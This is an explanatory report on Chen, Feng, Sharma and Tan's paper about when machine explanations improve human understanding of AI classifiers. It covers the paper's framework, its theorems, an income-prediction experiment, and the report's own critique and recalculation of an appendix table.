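# "Machine Explanations and Human Understanding": when explanations of AI predictions can help people

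## The question, and what studies measure as "understanding"

A machine-learning model that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks, usually gives a prediction without a reason. A machine explanation is information meant to show why the model made that prediction, such as a list of the features that most influenced it. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops these explanations, hope that people who see them will catch the model's mistakes and make better decisions than they would with the prediction alone.

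In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), Chacha Chen, Shi Feng, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan try to explain why that hope comes true in some experiments and fails in others. They argue that an explanation drawn only from a model can teach people about the model, but cannot help them judge the task or spot the model's errors unless they bring relevant knowledge of their own.

Chen and colleagues describe earlier experimental results as mixed and sometimes negative, and later work has not resolved the matter. Valerie Chen and Ameet Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, report that explanations did not help people detect fraud or match papers to peer reviewers. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of human studies, warns that transparent systems do not necessarily improve task performance. Such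 null results are also hard to interpret. The explanation may have been at fault, or, according to the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, the task may have left little room for any explanation to help.

When they wrote the paper, Chen, Feng and Tan were at the University of Chicago and Sharma was at Microsoft Research; Chen and Feng contributed equally. They first posted the preprint on 8 February 2022. That summer Chen gave a talk on it at a workshop on human-machine collaboration at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and Chen's home page lists a best-paper award from the workshop. The final version came out in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, after two rounds of revision. The paper also has a one-page entry, which ACM's *FAccT '23* (2023) labels an abstract, in the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and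 transparency held in Chicago in June 2023.

Four kinds of explanation recur in the experiments. Feature importance scores each part of the input by how much it counted towards the prediction. For example, a program might highlight the words in a hotel review that led the model to call it fake. An example-based explanation shows similar cases from the model's training data. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the case that would have received a different prediction, such as the same loan applicant with a higher income. Model confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer. Experimenters have also tried simple rules, written rationales and, where the model is small enough, the model itself.

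### Three things a study can measure

"Understanding" could mean a great deal, so Chen and colleagues look at what experimenters actually score when they claim to measure it. They find three targets. The task decision boundary, *f*, is the true mapping from inputs to correct labels. The model decision boundary, *g*, is the mapping from inputs to the labels that the model predicts. Model error, *z*, records whether the two differ for a given input *x*:

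*z*(*x*) = 1 if *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and 0 otherwise.

All three are facts about the task and the model, and none of them depends on a person.

Chen and colleagues illustrate them with a flat picture. One line separates the truly positive cases from the truly negative ones, a second line separates the cases the model labels positive from the rest, and the errors lie between the lines. As a made-up example, let each case be a point in a square, with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that run from 0 to 10. The correct label is positive whenever *x*₁ is below 5, so the true boundary is a vertical line. The model has learned a slanted line instead, and predicts positive whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ is below 10.

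| Case (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Correct label, *f* | Model's prediction, *g* | Model error, *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | positive | positive | 0 |
| (4, 8) | positive | negative | 1 |
| (7, 1) | negative | positive | 1 |
| (8, 6) | negative | negative | 0 |

The lines cross in the middle of the square, and the model is wrong in the two triangles between them. If the cases are spread evenly over the square, a quarter of them fall in those triangles, so the model is right 75 percent of the time.

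Chen and colleagues write *f*ᴴ, *g*ᴴ and *z*ᴴ for a person's own version of each function, and treat understanding as how close that version is to the actual function. Experimenters can't observe a person's versions directly, so they have to ask questions and score the answers. Someone who studies the model until she can reproduce its slanted line exactly will score 100 percent when asked to guess the model's predictions. If she then uses the same line to label the cases herself, she will score 75 percent, just as the model does, because she hasn't learned where the vertical line runs. So one experimenter could correctly report that she understands perfectly, and another that she has gained nothing over the model.

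Asking people to guess the model's output measures *g*. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, for example, gave participants profiles of criminal defendants along with explanations, and asked what the AI would predict. Experimenters can also measure *g* less directly by changing the input and asking what the model would do, asking people to alter the input until the prediction flips, or asking which feature had the most influence. Chen and colleagues call questions about influence a coarse inquiry into the model's boundary, which seems fair, since a person could name the most influential feature without knowing where the boundary lies.

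Measures of trust correspond to *z*, the model's errors. People should follow the model when it is right and reject its prediction when it is wrong, so which predictions they follow and reject reveals what they believe about its errors. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's prediction, doesn't show whether they followed the model in the right cases. Suppose a model gets eight of ten yes-or-no cases right and a person agrees with it on eight, an agreement rate of 80 percent. She scores ten out of ten if the two predictions she rejects are the model's errors, but only six if she rejects two correct predictions and accepts both errors.

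The most common measure is the accuracy of people's final decisions when they have the model's help, which tests their understanding of *f*. Participants see a case, the prediction and the explanation, and then answer the question themselves, such as whether a defendant will reoffend within two years.

In many experiments, the measures for *z* and *f* are equivalent. When there are only two possible labels and the person can see the prediction, knowing whether the model is wrong is the same as knowing the correct label. If the model predicts "will reoffend" and is wrong, the correct label must be "will not reoffend". Conversely, anyone who knows the correct label can tell whether the prediction is wrong. A participant's score for spotting errors must therefore equal her score for final accuracy. The two scores can differ when there are three labels, because someone who correctly rejects "sports"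 as the topic of a news article still has to choose between "politics" and "business", and may choose wrongly. They can also differ if the experimenter hides the prediction, because the person then has nothing to compare her answer with.

Different people need to understand different targets, so an explanation that serves one person well could be useless to another. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors, judges and loan officers mainly want to understand *f* better. A defendant or a rejected loan applicant may care more about *g*, and especially *z*, because they might appeal. Developers look for errors so that they can change the model, and auditors check whether the model's boundary and its errors comply with the law.

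### The survey behind the scheme

The three targets come from a review of published experiments. Chen and colleagues built on a survey by Vivian Lai, Chen, Tan and others that covers more than 100 papers on human-AI decision making. From this literature, they selected papers that used machine-learning models and explanations to try to improve human understanding, and that measured this understanding quantitatively in human studies. They count 32 such papers in the text of the final version and summarize the studies in an appendix table.

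For each study, the table lists the type of model, whether participants saw its prediction, the kinds of explanation they received, and which of *g*, *z* and *f* the researchers measured. The models range from logistic regression to deep neural networks, and a few are "Wizard of Oz" models, whose outputs the experimenters make up.

The citations in the paper's introduction bear on why studies disagree about whether explanations improve understanding, though Chen and colleagues do not dwell on this. They cite 17 works under *f* and 15 of these again under *z*, which is unsurprising because the two often amount to the same thing. They cite 16 works under *g*, but only 5 of these also appear under *f*. Most of the researchers who tested whether people could follow the model therefore did not test whether those people made better decisions. Studies that reach opposite conclusions about understanding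 may have measured different things. This probably accounts for some of the disagreement, but it cannot account for all of it, because studies of final accuracy also disagree among themselves.

In their 2022 workshop abstract, Chen and colleagues claimed that the three concepts cover "all" existing quantitative measures of understanding. In the journal abstract, they changed "all" to "most". They still write in the body of the final version that they know of no quantitative behavioral measure outside the three, so they seem to have made the change out of caution rather than because they found a counterexample.

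They deliberately leave some things out, including what people report about their own experience, such as how much mental effort an explanation took or how useful they found it. There is a good case for this, since people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. But counting only right and wrong answers will show that an explanation failed, not why. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* lists one possible cause among its pitfalls, which is that explanations can be so technical or visually complicated that even experts may struggle with them.

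The scheme is also designed for classification, where each case has a correct label. It does not easily fit text generation. When a language model writes a summary or a letter, many different outputs may be acceptable, so *f* has no single value, and *z* cannot be defined without *f*.

### What the person brings

The last part of the framework is what people know before they see any explanation, or remember once they have seen it. Chen and colleagues call this human intuition, *H*, and use the term broadly for any knowledge or belief a person has about the particular task, whether right or wrong. For a doctor who reads prostate scans, *H* might include where the prostate lies and the link between dark areas and tumors. For someone judging whether a film review is favorable, it is the ability to understand the language. For someone predicting reoffending, it might be the hunch that older people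 tend not to reoffend. *H* does not include general abilities, such as telling apart the colors on a chart of feature importance.

"Machine Explanations and Human Understanding" uses the word "intuition" rather than "belief" or "prior". It treats "belief" as too narrow because knowledge is not usually counted as belief, though many philosophers would object, since on the standard view knowledge is one kind of belief. The reason for avoiding "prior" matters more to the argument. A person holds a prior before seeing the evidence, whereas an explanation can itself bring an intuition to mind. For example, a reader may have no view about place names in hotel reviews until she sees that the model relied on one.

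Chen and colleagues place tasks on a continuous spectrum from emulation to discovery, according to how much people know about them. In an emulation task, people already know the right answer and the model is built to imitate them, as in recognizing objects in photographs or sorting articles by topic. Formally, *f*ᴴ equals *f* for every input. In a discovery task, people do not reliably know the right answer; predicting reoffending and detecting fake reviews are the standard examples. Chen and colleagues leave it to whoever designs an experiment to decide which label applies.

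In an emulation task, a developer who sees that the model has called a photograph of a dog a cat already knows the correct label, the prediction and the error. She may still want an explanation because she does not know which other photographs the model will get wrong. Chen and colleagues distinguish local understanding, which concerns one case, from global understanding, which concerns the whole mapping. In the square above, local understanding is knowing that the model errs at (4, 8), and global understanding is knowing the shape of the two triangles. They concede that global understanding is often the real goal, but their main argument addresses local understanding and assumes that the person's ideas stay fixed. They treat global understanding in an appendix.

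In discovery tasks, the goal is complementary performance, where a person working with an AI does better than either does alone. If a judge is right 70 percent of the time, a model 80 percent, and the two together 77 percent, the pair does better than the judge alone but worse than the model alone. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* also warns that a person and an AI that perform about equally well will not necessarily do better together.

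When there are two labels and the person sees the model's prediction, the number of cases the pair gets right is the number the model gets right, plus the errors the person overrules, minus the correct predictions she overrules. The pair therefore beats the model only if she overrules more errors than correct predictions. If a model gets 80 cases out of 100 right, a person who overrules 12 of its 20 errors and 7 of its correct predictions raises the total to 85. A person who overrules ten predictions at random will, on average, fix two errors and reverse eight correct answers, which lowers the total to 74.

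## The formal argument that explanations need human intuitions

To do better than the model, a person needs some sign of which predictions are wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation alone cannot give her that sign. They made the argument in prose in a 2022 preprint, then restated it as two theorems and a corollary in the final version of *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, dated May 2023. The proofs use a causal diagram, in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable helps determine the second.

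### The diagram and how to read it

The diagram starts with *X*, the input, such as a hotel review. An arrow runs from *X* through the model *g* to its prediction, *Ŷ*. A dashed line through *f* joins *X* to *Y*, the correct label. This line has no arrowhead because the causal direction varies from task to task. A tumor causes the dark patch on a scan, so in that task the label causes the input, whereas the words in a film review determine whether it counts as favorable. Arrows from *Y* and *Ŷ* lead to *Z*, which records whether the prediction is wrong.

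Chen and colleagues add the person's own versions of these variables: what she thinks the correct label is (*Y*ᴴ), what she thinks the model predicts (*Ŷ*ᴴ) and whether she thinks the model is wrong (*Z*ᴴ). All three come from *H*, her intuitions about the task. Dashed lines connect the three because her reasoning could run in either direction. She may decide that the model is wrong because she already has her own answer, or settle on an answer because she distrusts the model.

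The proofs use d-separation, a rule for telling from a causal diagram which variables carry information about which others. *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) describes the basic idea as treating variables as dependent if a path connects them and independent if none does. What someone already knows can close a path or open one. For example, rain makes the ground wet, and wet ground makes people slip. Someone who knows that the ground is wet learns nothing more about the risk of slipping from hearing that it rained, because knowing the middle variable closes the path.

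The opposite happens at a collider, a variable that two arrows lead into. Two tossed coins carry no information about each other, but someone who knows they landed differently can look at one and know the other. *Z* is a collider, so someone who spots an error in a two-label task also learns the correct label.

Applied to the whole diagram, the rule implies that once the case and the person's intuitions are fixed, nothing else connects her three answers to the true ones. Any improvement in her answers has to come from an assumption about what she knows or from something the experimenter shows her.

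### What changes when people see the prediction

In standard causal analysis, the *do* operator represents setting a variable from outside, as an experimenter does when assigning patients to a drug. It cuts the arrows into that variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Chen and colleagues introduced an operator called *show* to represent giving a person information. Applying *show* to the prediction *Ŷ* draws an arrow from it to the person's version of the prediction and removes every other arrow into that version, which makes the two equal. Unlike *do*, *show* can add arrows and turn an ambiguous dashed line into a definite one.

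The *show* operation is mostly a matter of notation, since Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that an ordinary intervention can always express it. They also warn against reading *show* as a conditional probability, because someone who sees the prediction reaches her answer by a different process from someone who doesn't. Her accuracy is therefore not simply the accuracy of unaided people on some subset of cases.

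Two conditions, whether the task is emulation or discovery and whether the person sees the prediction, give four cases.

| Task | Prediction | What the person has right | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Shown | The label, the prediction and the error | Nothing about this case |
| Emulation | Hidden | The label | How her guess at the prediction relates to her view of the error |
| Discovery | Shown | The prediction | Whether her answer shapes her view of the error, or the reverse |
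| Discovery | Hidden | Nothing for certain | Every link |

A developer debugging an image classifier is in the first row, and an auditor trying to predict what the same classifier would do with a new photograph is in the second. Most experiments on decision making belong in the third row, where the diagram allows two explanations for a rise in accuracy. People may have made better decisions because they trusted the model more appropriately, as experimenters tend to conclude, or the prediction may have improved their answers directly, without changing their sense of when the model goes wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that the data alone cannot separate these explanations.

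### The theorems

In the diagram, an explanation, *E*, is a function of *g*. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for scoring features, approximate *g* with a simple model and take the scores from that model. Methods for counterfactual explanations also query *g*. None of these methods uses *f*, so the explanation gives no further information about *f* to anyone who already knows *g*. *E* also has no link to *H*. People who design explanations do rely on general facts about people, such as that nobody can take in every parameter of a large model, but those facts have nothing to do with the particular task.

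Theorem 1 covers cases where the prediction is hidden. It states that an explanation drawn from *g* alone can improve a person's understanding of the model's boundary, meaning that it can raise the correlation between the person's guess *Ŷ*ᴴ and the actual prediction *Ŷ*. Without the explanation, no path connects the two once the case is fixed. The explanation creates one, because *g* determines both the prediction and the explanation, and the person sees the explanation. The theorem holds for both emulation and discovery. It shows only that improvement is possible, since Chen and colleagues assume that people process whatever information they have rationally.

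Theorem 2 states that when a person sees the prediction, an explanation drawn from *g* alone cannot improve her understanding of the task boundary or of the model's error. In an emulation task, she has nothing left to learn about the case. In a discovery task, d-separation implies that *E* is independent of both *Y* and *Z* given *g* and *X*, so the explanation adds nothing to what the model already provides, and the model provides nothing better than *Ŷ*. A person with no intuitions about the task should therefore follow the prediction, with or without an explanation.

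Corollary 2.1 is that complementary performance in discovery tasks is impossible "without extra assumptions about human intuitions", because someone who accepts every prediction gets the same score as the model.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who has to sort texts by topic and understands no human language. A program highlights "basketball" in an article that the model has labeled as sports. The alien sees only a string of bits, but it can learn that the model associates that string with sports, as Theorem 1 allows. It doesn't learn what makes an article a sports article, and it can't tell if the model has mistaken a report on a basketball player's divorce for a match report. Sorting articles by topic, which is an emulation task for people, is a discovery task for the alien.

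The second step of the proof assumes that *g* contains no information that would improve its own prediction. Chen and colleagues explain in a footnote that this rules out a model that gives a bad prediction along with an explanation that would directly correct it. Real models can violate this assumption. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever its score is above 50 percent, but its answers are wrong more often than right when the score is between 50 and 60 percent. A person who saw the score could improve the predictions by reversing every "yes" in that range. But she would know to do this only if someone had compared the scores with the correct labels and told her the result, which would be information about *z*. So relaxing the assumption would not help the alien much.

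### Two ways that intuitions can help

A person who knows something about the task can use an explanation to apply that knowledge to the model. Chen and colleagues call this activating the knowledge. She may have a relevance intuition, a belief about which features should matter. If she believes race shouldn't matter and sees that a model relied on it to predict reoffending, she may doubt the prediction. She may also have a mechanism intuition, a belief about how a feature should affect the answer. If she believes that education makes reoffending less likely, and the model predicts that a defendant will reoffend because he is well educated, she has a reason to overrule it.

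She already held these beliefs, but she couldn't apply them to the model until she saw what it had relied on. In the diagram, an arrow now runs from *E* to *H*. If the intuitions that the explanation activates correlate with the model's actual errors, *Z*ᴴ is no longer independent of *Z*. She becomes better at spotting errors, and because *Z* is a collider, her answers also improve. Chen and colleagues stress that whether explanations help depends on the quality of the intuitions. They suggest that people have few useful ones about fake reviews, which would explain why explanations have had limited benefits there.

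Explanations can also expand what people know. In one dataset of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a strong sign that a review is fake, which strikes most people as absurd. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. Crowdworkers wrote the fake reviews about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention specific details such as the street or the neighborhood. A reader who sees the word highlighted and works out the second reason has learned something general about fake reviews that she can use on the next case. The diagram represents this with an arrow from the explanation to the reader's intuitions at the next time step. The alien would still learn nothing, because working out the second reason requires some idea of how people make up stories.

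Readers may need help to work out why a word is predictive. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied similar puzzles in Amazon reviews. For example, "fit" predicts a negative review of a car product, because buyers seldom mention the fit unless it is bad. The researchers gave 300 participants different combinations of three aids: a pie chart of how many training reviews with the word were positive and negative, examples of those reviews, and common phrases from them. Participants did best with the chart plus either examples or phrases. With the chart alone, they could tell which sentiment the word predicted, but they did not find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Qu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants invented reasons why randomly highlighted words mattered, so people can evidently expand their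 intuitions with a false theory.

The pie chart goes beyond *g* because it counts the ratings that buyers gave. This fits the main practical advice in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, to build *f* and *z* into explanations. Even an explanation perfectly faithful to the model, which researchers have put much effort into achieving, describes only *g*. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how often the model errs on cases with known labels, for instance that it is 90 percent accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. They also want researchers to state which intuitions they expect participants to use, and to measure or control those intuitions.

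### Testing the argument

The objections that follow are original analysis rather than points that Chen and colleagues make, and the numbers are invented.

The proof of Theorem 2 describes a person who has no intuitions, while the corollary describes researchers who make no assumptions about a person's intuitions. A radiologist who knows what tumors look like may catch the model's errors even if the experimenter assumed nothing about her knowledge. The argument therefore supports only the narrower claims that people with no relevant intuitions cannot achieve complementary performance, and that researchers cannot derive complementary performance for anyone else without specifying what that person knows.

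The independence in Theorem 2 is also conditional on *g*, the entire model, but a participant usually sees one prediction. In the earlier example of points in a square, a novice who sees only that the model labels (2, 3) positive can do little more than guess at other points, and will be right about half the time. If an explanation shows her the model's slanted line, and she knows that the model is usually right, she can label new points herself and match its 75 percent accuracy. She has then learned a good deal about *f* from an explanation of *g*, without any intuitions about the task.

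This does not refute Theorem 2, which concerns the case in front of her, where she can already see the prediction and should simply follow it. But it counts against the abstract's broader statement that explanations "cannot improve human understanding of task decision boundary" without assumptions about intuitions. In their appendix on global understanding, Chen and colleagues say more carefully that people's understanding of *f* and *z* cannot go beyond *g*. A novice may start far below that limit, so explanations could still improve her understanding.

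*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) presents a related theorem about an ideal agent who knows how features and outcomes go together across all cases. A program computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, so the explanation gives her no information beyond what they already contain. By the same reasoning, if she can see everything the model sees, she gains nothing from the prediction either, yet few people would call predictions useless. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who expects explanations to help must be assuming that people fall short of the ideal. For example, a short list of important features may be easier to use than a full medical record, even though it contains less information.

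Model confidence poses a harder problem for Theorem 2. Chen and colleagues count it as an explanation in their survey, and it comes from *g* alone. Suppose a model makes 100 "yes" predictions, 50 with 90 percent confidence and 50 with 60 percent. Suppose also that its confidence is calibrated, so predictions with 60 percent confidence are right 60 percent of the time. On average, 5 of the first 50 will be wrong and 20 of the second 50. A person with no intuitions can see which predictions are riskier, but "yes" is still the best answer in every case, so her accuracy stays at 75 percent. If she overrules all 50 of the less confident predictions, she corrects 20 errors but makes 30 right answers wrong, and her accuracy falls to 65 percent.

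Whether her understanding of *z* has improved depends on how it is measured. Theorem 2 uses the correlation between the person's view of the error and the actual error. If she marks the 50 less confident predictions as wrong, her marks correlate at about 0.35 with the real errors, whereas someone who accepts every prediction identifies none of them. An explanation drawn from *g* alone has therefore improved her understanding of model error as measured by correlation, which the theorem rules out. Her understanding has not improved if it is measured by accuracy, which Chen and colleagues use elsewhere.

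The difference matters once people can do more than say yes or no. Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, while not ordering one scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.7. Suppose the 100 "yes" predictions are for 100 patients. If the doctor knows only that the model is right 75 percent of the time, she will order a biopsy for everyone and can expect 75 points. If she can see the model's confidence in each prediction, she will order biopsies only for the 50 patients at 90 percent. She can then expect 45 points from those patients and 35 from the other 50, a total of 80, without using any medical knowledge of her own.

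Chen and colleagues could reply that calibration is information about *z*, because someone has to compare the model's confidence with the correct labels before anyone can know that 40 percent of the less confident predictions are wrong. On this view, calibrated confidence is an example of the explanations they recommend, with *z* built in, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it. That seems right, but the same point applies to the theorem's advice that a person without intuitions should follow the model. She has no reason to follow it unless she knows that it is usually right, which is also information about *z*. If the alien may know the model's overall accuracy, it is hard to see why it may not know the accuracy at each level of confidence.

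Even where the argument holds, it shows only that intuitions are necessary, and they may still do harm. Chen and colleagues use the word "Chicago" first as an example of a feature that people rightly consider irrelevant to whether a review is fake, and then as an example of one that does indicate fakes. Suppose the word drives 20 "fake" predictions, 18 of which are correct. A reader who trusts her intuition that the word is irrelevant and overrules all 20 will fix 2 errors and introduce 18. Without the explanation, she might have left all 20 alone. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) reports evidence from a field experiment that explanations make conflicts between a model and people's prior beliefs more noticeable, and that this affects the quality of their decisions.

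## The authors' experiment on predicting income

An intuition, whether good or bad, should change how people respond to an explanation. Chen and colleagues tested this in an experiment, trying to control what participants knew about the task. Participants saw profiles giving only a person's education and age, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Most people have beliefs about what leads to a high income, but nobody can know every stranger's salary, so this is a discovery task.

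Chen and colleagues invented the predictions and explanations instead of using a real model. This let them choose exactly how each explanation would fit or clash with what people believe. Each explanation named one of the two features as the one the AI had used.

The authors recruited 242 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. For 136 participants, the features were labeled "education" and "age". The other 106 saw "feature A" and "feature B", with values between 0 and 1, so a master's degree appeared as 0.85 and an age of 25 as 0.13. The anonymous names were meant to remove people's intuitions, especially about which feature mattered more. Every participant judged eight profiles in random order. The median time for the whole study was 3.32 minutes, or less than 25 seconds per profile.

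### The eight profiles

Chen and colleagues assumed that people have two intuitions about income. The relevance intuition is that education matters more than age, and the mechanism intuition is that income rises with both. They used only profiles of people in their twenties with a master's degree and people in their late forties who had left school after middle school, so that age and education suggested opposite predictions. For an older person with a master's degree, both features suggest a high income, regardless of which matters more.

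Two kinds of profile, two predictions and two possible explanations make eight combinations.

| Item | Profile | AI's prediction | Highlighted feature | Relevance intuition | Mechanism intuition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Master's degree, aged 23–26 | High income | Education | Met | Met |
| B | Middle school, aged 46–49 | Low income | Education | Met | Met |
| C | Master's degree, aged 23–26 | Low income | Age | Violated | Met |
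| D | Middle school, aged 46–49 | High income | Age | Violated | Met |
| E | Master's degree, aged 23–26 | Low income | Education | Met | Violated |
| F | Middle school, aged 46–49 | High income | Education | Met | Violated |
| G | Master's degree, aged 23–26 | High income | Age | Violated | Violated |
| H | Middle school, aged 46–49 | Low income | Age | Violated | Violated |

In item C, the AI predicts a low income because the person is young, which is a sensible use of age, but age is the less important feature. In item E, it predicts a low income because the person has a master's degree, which is the more important feature, but used in the wrong direction. In item G, it predicts a high income because the person is young. This violates both intuitions, but the two errors cancel out, so someone who held both intuitions would have made the same prediction from the profile alone. The same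 is true of item H. The predictions therefore fit the assumed intuitions in A, B, G and H, and go against them in C, D, E and F.

Before seeing any profiles, participants in the named-feature group answered questions about how education and age relate to income. Only 70 of the 136 held both assumed intuitions. These intuitions might seem safe to take for granted, so the result is a good argument for the authors' advice to measure them.

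### How often people agreed with the AI

Participants who saw anonymous features agreed with 70.64 percent of the AI's predictions, compared with 54.32 percent for those who saw named features (*p* < 0.001). Chen and colleagues conclude that people without strong intuitions tend to rely on the AI. Someone who ignored the AI and answered only from the two intuitions would agree with it on four of the eight items, or 50 percent, which is close to the named-feature figure.

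Under the formal argument, people with no intuitions should accept every AI prediction, but the anonymous group accepted far fewer. They had little reason to accept them all, since the instructions gave no accuracy figure and warned that the AI was "not perfect".

The groups also differed in more than the feature names. The anonymous group read that a neural network had combined education, age and "many other factors" into features A and B. Participants could reasonably have assumed that these two numbers summarized a lot of information, and trusted the AI more for that reason. Only the named-feature group answered the questions about intuitions, which may have encouraged them to judge the profiles by those intuitions. Chen and colleagues report randomly assigning participants to one of two sets of profiles with slightly different ages, but they do not report randomly assigning them to the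 named and anonymous conditions. Any of these could account for part of the gap.

For their other tests, Chen and colleagues included only the 70 people who held both intuitions. These participants agreed with the AI 90.71 percent of the time when the item met both intuitions (A and B). Agreement was only 25.00 percent when just relevance was violated (C and D) and 22.14 percent when just mechanism was violated (E and F), but it was 83.57 percent when both were violated (G and H).

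Chen and colleagues warn against treating the two steep drops as strong evidence that people use explanations to catch bad predictions. In C, D, E and F, the prediction itself contradicts what these participants believe, so someone who never looked at the explanation would still accept that a person with a master's degree has a high income and reject the opposite.

Only the comparison between 90.71 and 83.57 percent isolates the effect of the explanation. The predictions in G and H are the same as in A and B, for the same kinds of people, and only the highlighted feature changes. Participants accepted the same prediction less often when the AI seemed to have reached it for a bad reason. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.017), but it would not be significant under a strict correction for the four hypotheses tested, which would require a value below 0.0125.

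The gap is also small. Each percentage covers 140 answers, two from each of 70 people. People agreed 127 times when the AI highlighted education and 117 times when it highlighted age, a difference of 10 answers. Eight of those 10 come from the profile with a master's degree, where the counts were 60 and 52. For the middle-school profile, they were 67 and 65.

Chen and colleagues do not test a second comparison of this kind, between items C and D and items E and F. Both pairs have the same predictions, and only the highlighted feature changes. The 70 participants agreed with the AI 35 times out of 140 on C and D, and 31 times out of 140 on E and F. When a prediction contradicted their own view, the reason the AI gave for it hardly mattered.

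### An apparent slip in the appendix

A table in the appendix of *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* lists agreement for each item, but its column for the anonymous group cannot be right as labeled. The recalculation below is this report's own, not Chen and colleagues'.

The eight entries in that column average about 45 percent, but the main text gives 70.64 percent for the same people and the same items. The entries are also impossible as shares of 106 people. The first is 40.75 percent, but 43 people out of 106 would be 40.57 percent and 44 would be 41.51 percent. Brown et al. (2016), in *The GRIM test*, used a similar check, of whether a reported average is possible for the sample size, to find many anomalies in psychology papers. The column for the named-feature group passes the check, because each entry is an exact share of the 70 people with both intuitions.

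The anonymous entries do make sense as standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary. If *k* people out of *n* agree, and each agreement counts as 1 and each disagreement as 0, the sample standard deviation is

√( *k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ).

With *n* = 106 and *k* = 84, this is the square root of 84 × 22 / (106 × 105), or 0.4075, which matches the first entry. Whole numbers of people also reproduce the other seven entries.

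| Item | Printed entry, anonymous group | Recovered count out of 106 | Recovered agreement, anonymous group | Agreement among the 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.75% | 84 | 79.2% | 85.7% |
| B | 45.26% | 76 | 71.7% | 95.7% |
| C | 41.41% | 83 | 78.3% | 32.9% |
| D | 39.31% | 86 | 81.1% | 17.1% |
| E | 47.25% | 71 | 67.0% | 28.6% |
| F | 48.70% | 66 | 62.3% | 15.7% |
| G | 48.45% | 67 | 63.2% | 74.3% |
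| H | 48.70% | 66 | 62.3% | 92.9% |

The formula gives the same result for 84 agreements as for 22, but the main text resolves this ambiguity. The counts in the table add up to 599 agreements out of 848 answers, or 70.64 percent, which exactly matches the published figure. Replacing any count with the smaller count that gives the same result would lower the total. It therefore seems very likely that someone copied the standard deviations into the column in place of the averages. The error does not affect the results in the main text, but it hides how the anonymous group responded to each item.

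### What the recovered counts add

Anonymous names did not remove every intuition, since it still mattered which feature the AI highlighted. In items A to D, a high value of the highlighted feature is paired with a prediction of high income, or a low value with low income. The anonymous group agreed with 77.6 percent of these predictions. They agreed with 63.7 percent in items E to H, where a high value is paired with low income, or a low value with high income.

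Participants seem to have kept an intuition about mechanism. They did not know what feature A was, but many apparently expected a higher value to mean a higher income. Chen and colleagues partly anticipated this, since they expected the anonymous names to limit intuitions about relevance in particular. But the participants' expectation might only be a general habit of assuming that high numbers go together, rather than an intuition about the task, in which case it falls outside what Chen and colleagues mean by *H*.

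The comparison that isolates the effect of the explanation can also be made within the anonymous group. They agreed with 75.5 percent of the predictions in A and B and 62.7 percent in G and H, a gap of about 13 points, compared with 7 points for the people with both intuitions. The samples are too small to show that the two gaps really differ. But there is no sign that people with richer intuitions responded more strongly to a bad explanation, though one might have expected them to, most likely because they already had an answer of their own. These 70 people gave the answer that their intuitions pointed to 82 percent of the time, whatever the AI predicted or highlighted.

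The counts also change how the headline result looks. On the four items where the prediction fits the assumed intuitions, the 70 agreed with the AI more often than the anonymous group did (87.1 percent compared with 69.1 percent). On the four where it goes against them, the 70 agreed 23.6 percent of the time and the anonymous group 72.2 percent. The anonymous group therefore accepted both kinds of prediction at about the same rate.

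The finding that people without intuitions agree more with an AI therefore depends on the mix of items. Chen and colleagues made half of the predictions go against intuition, which suited their other tests. If 90 percent of the predictions had fitted the intuitions, and people had responded to each kind of item as they did in the experiment, the 70 would have agreed with the AI about 81 percent of the time and the anonymous group about 69 percent, which would reverse the result. The two groups would have agreed equally often if about 73 percent of the predictions had fitted. In practice, people might also come to trust an AI whose predictions usually fitted their intuitions, which would raise the 81 percent figure.

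These figures compare the anonymous group with only the 70 people in the named-feature group who shared the assumed intuitions. The appendix does not break down the other 66 people's answers by item. Based on the published totals, those 66 agreed with the AI about 53 percent of the time overall, so they were no more inclined to defer to it than the 70 were. Evidently, people whose intuitions about income differed from the assumed ones did not behave as if they had no intuitions.

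### Agreement without correct answers

Chen and colleagues call their first hypothesis "over-reliance without intuition", but their experiment cannot measure over-reliance. People rely on an AI too much only if they accept wrong predictions, and none of the profiles has a correct answer because the people in them do not exist. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether participants who rejected a prediction were right to do so.

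In the framework's terms, the experiment measures *z*ᴴ, what people believe about the model's errors, but has no *z*, the actual errors, to compare it with. Comparing A and B with G and H can therefore show that an explanation changed what people believed, but not that their beliefs became more accurate, though Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as an ideal test of whether explanations improve people's understanding of model error. If young people with master's degrees do mostly earn high incomes, the explanation misled the eight participants who were put off by the mention of age.

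The experiment also has no group that saw predictions without explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations helped either group. A direct test of Theorem 2 would need both that comparison and correct answers.

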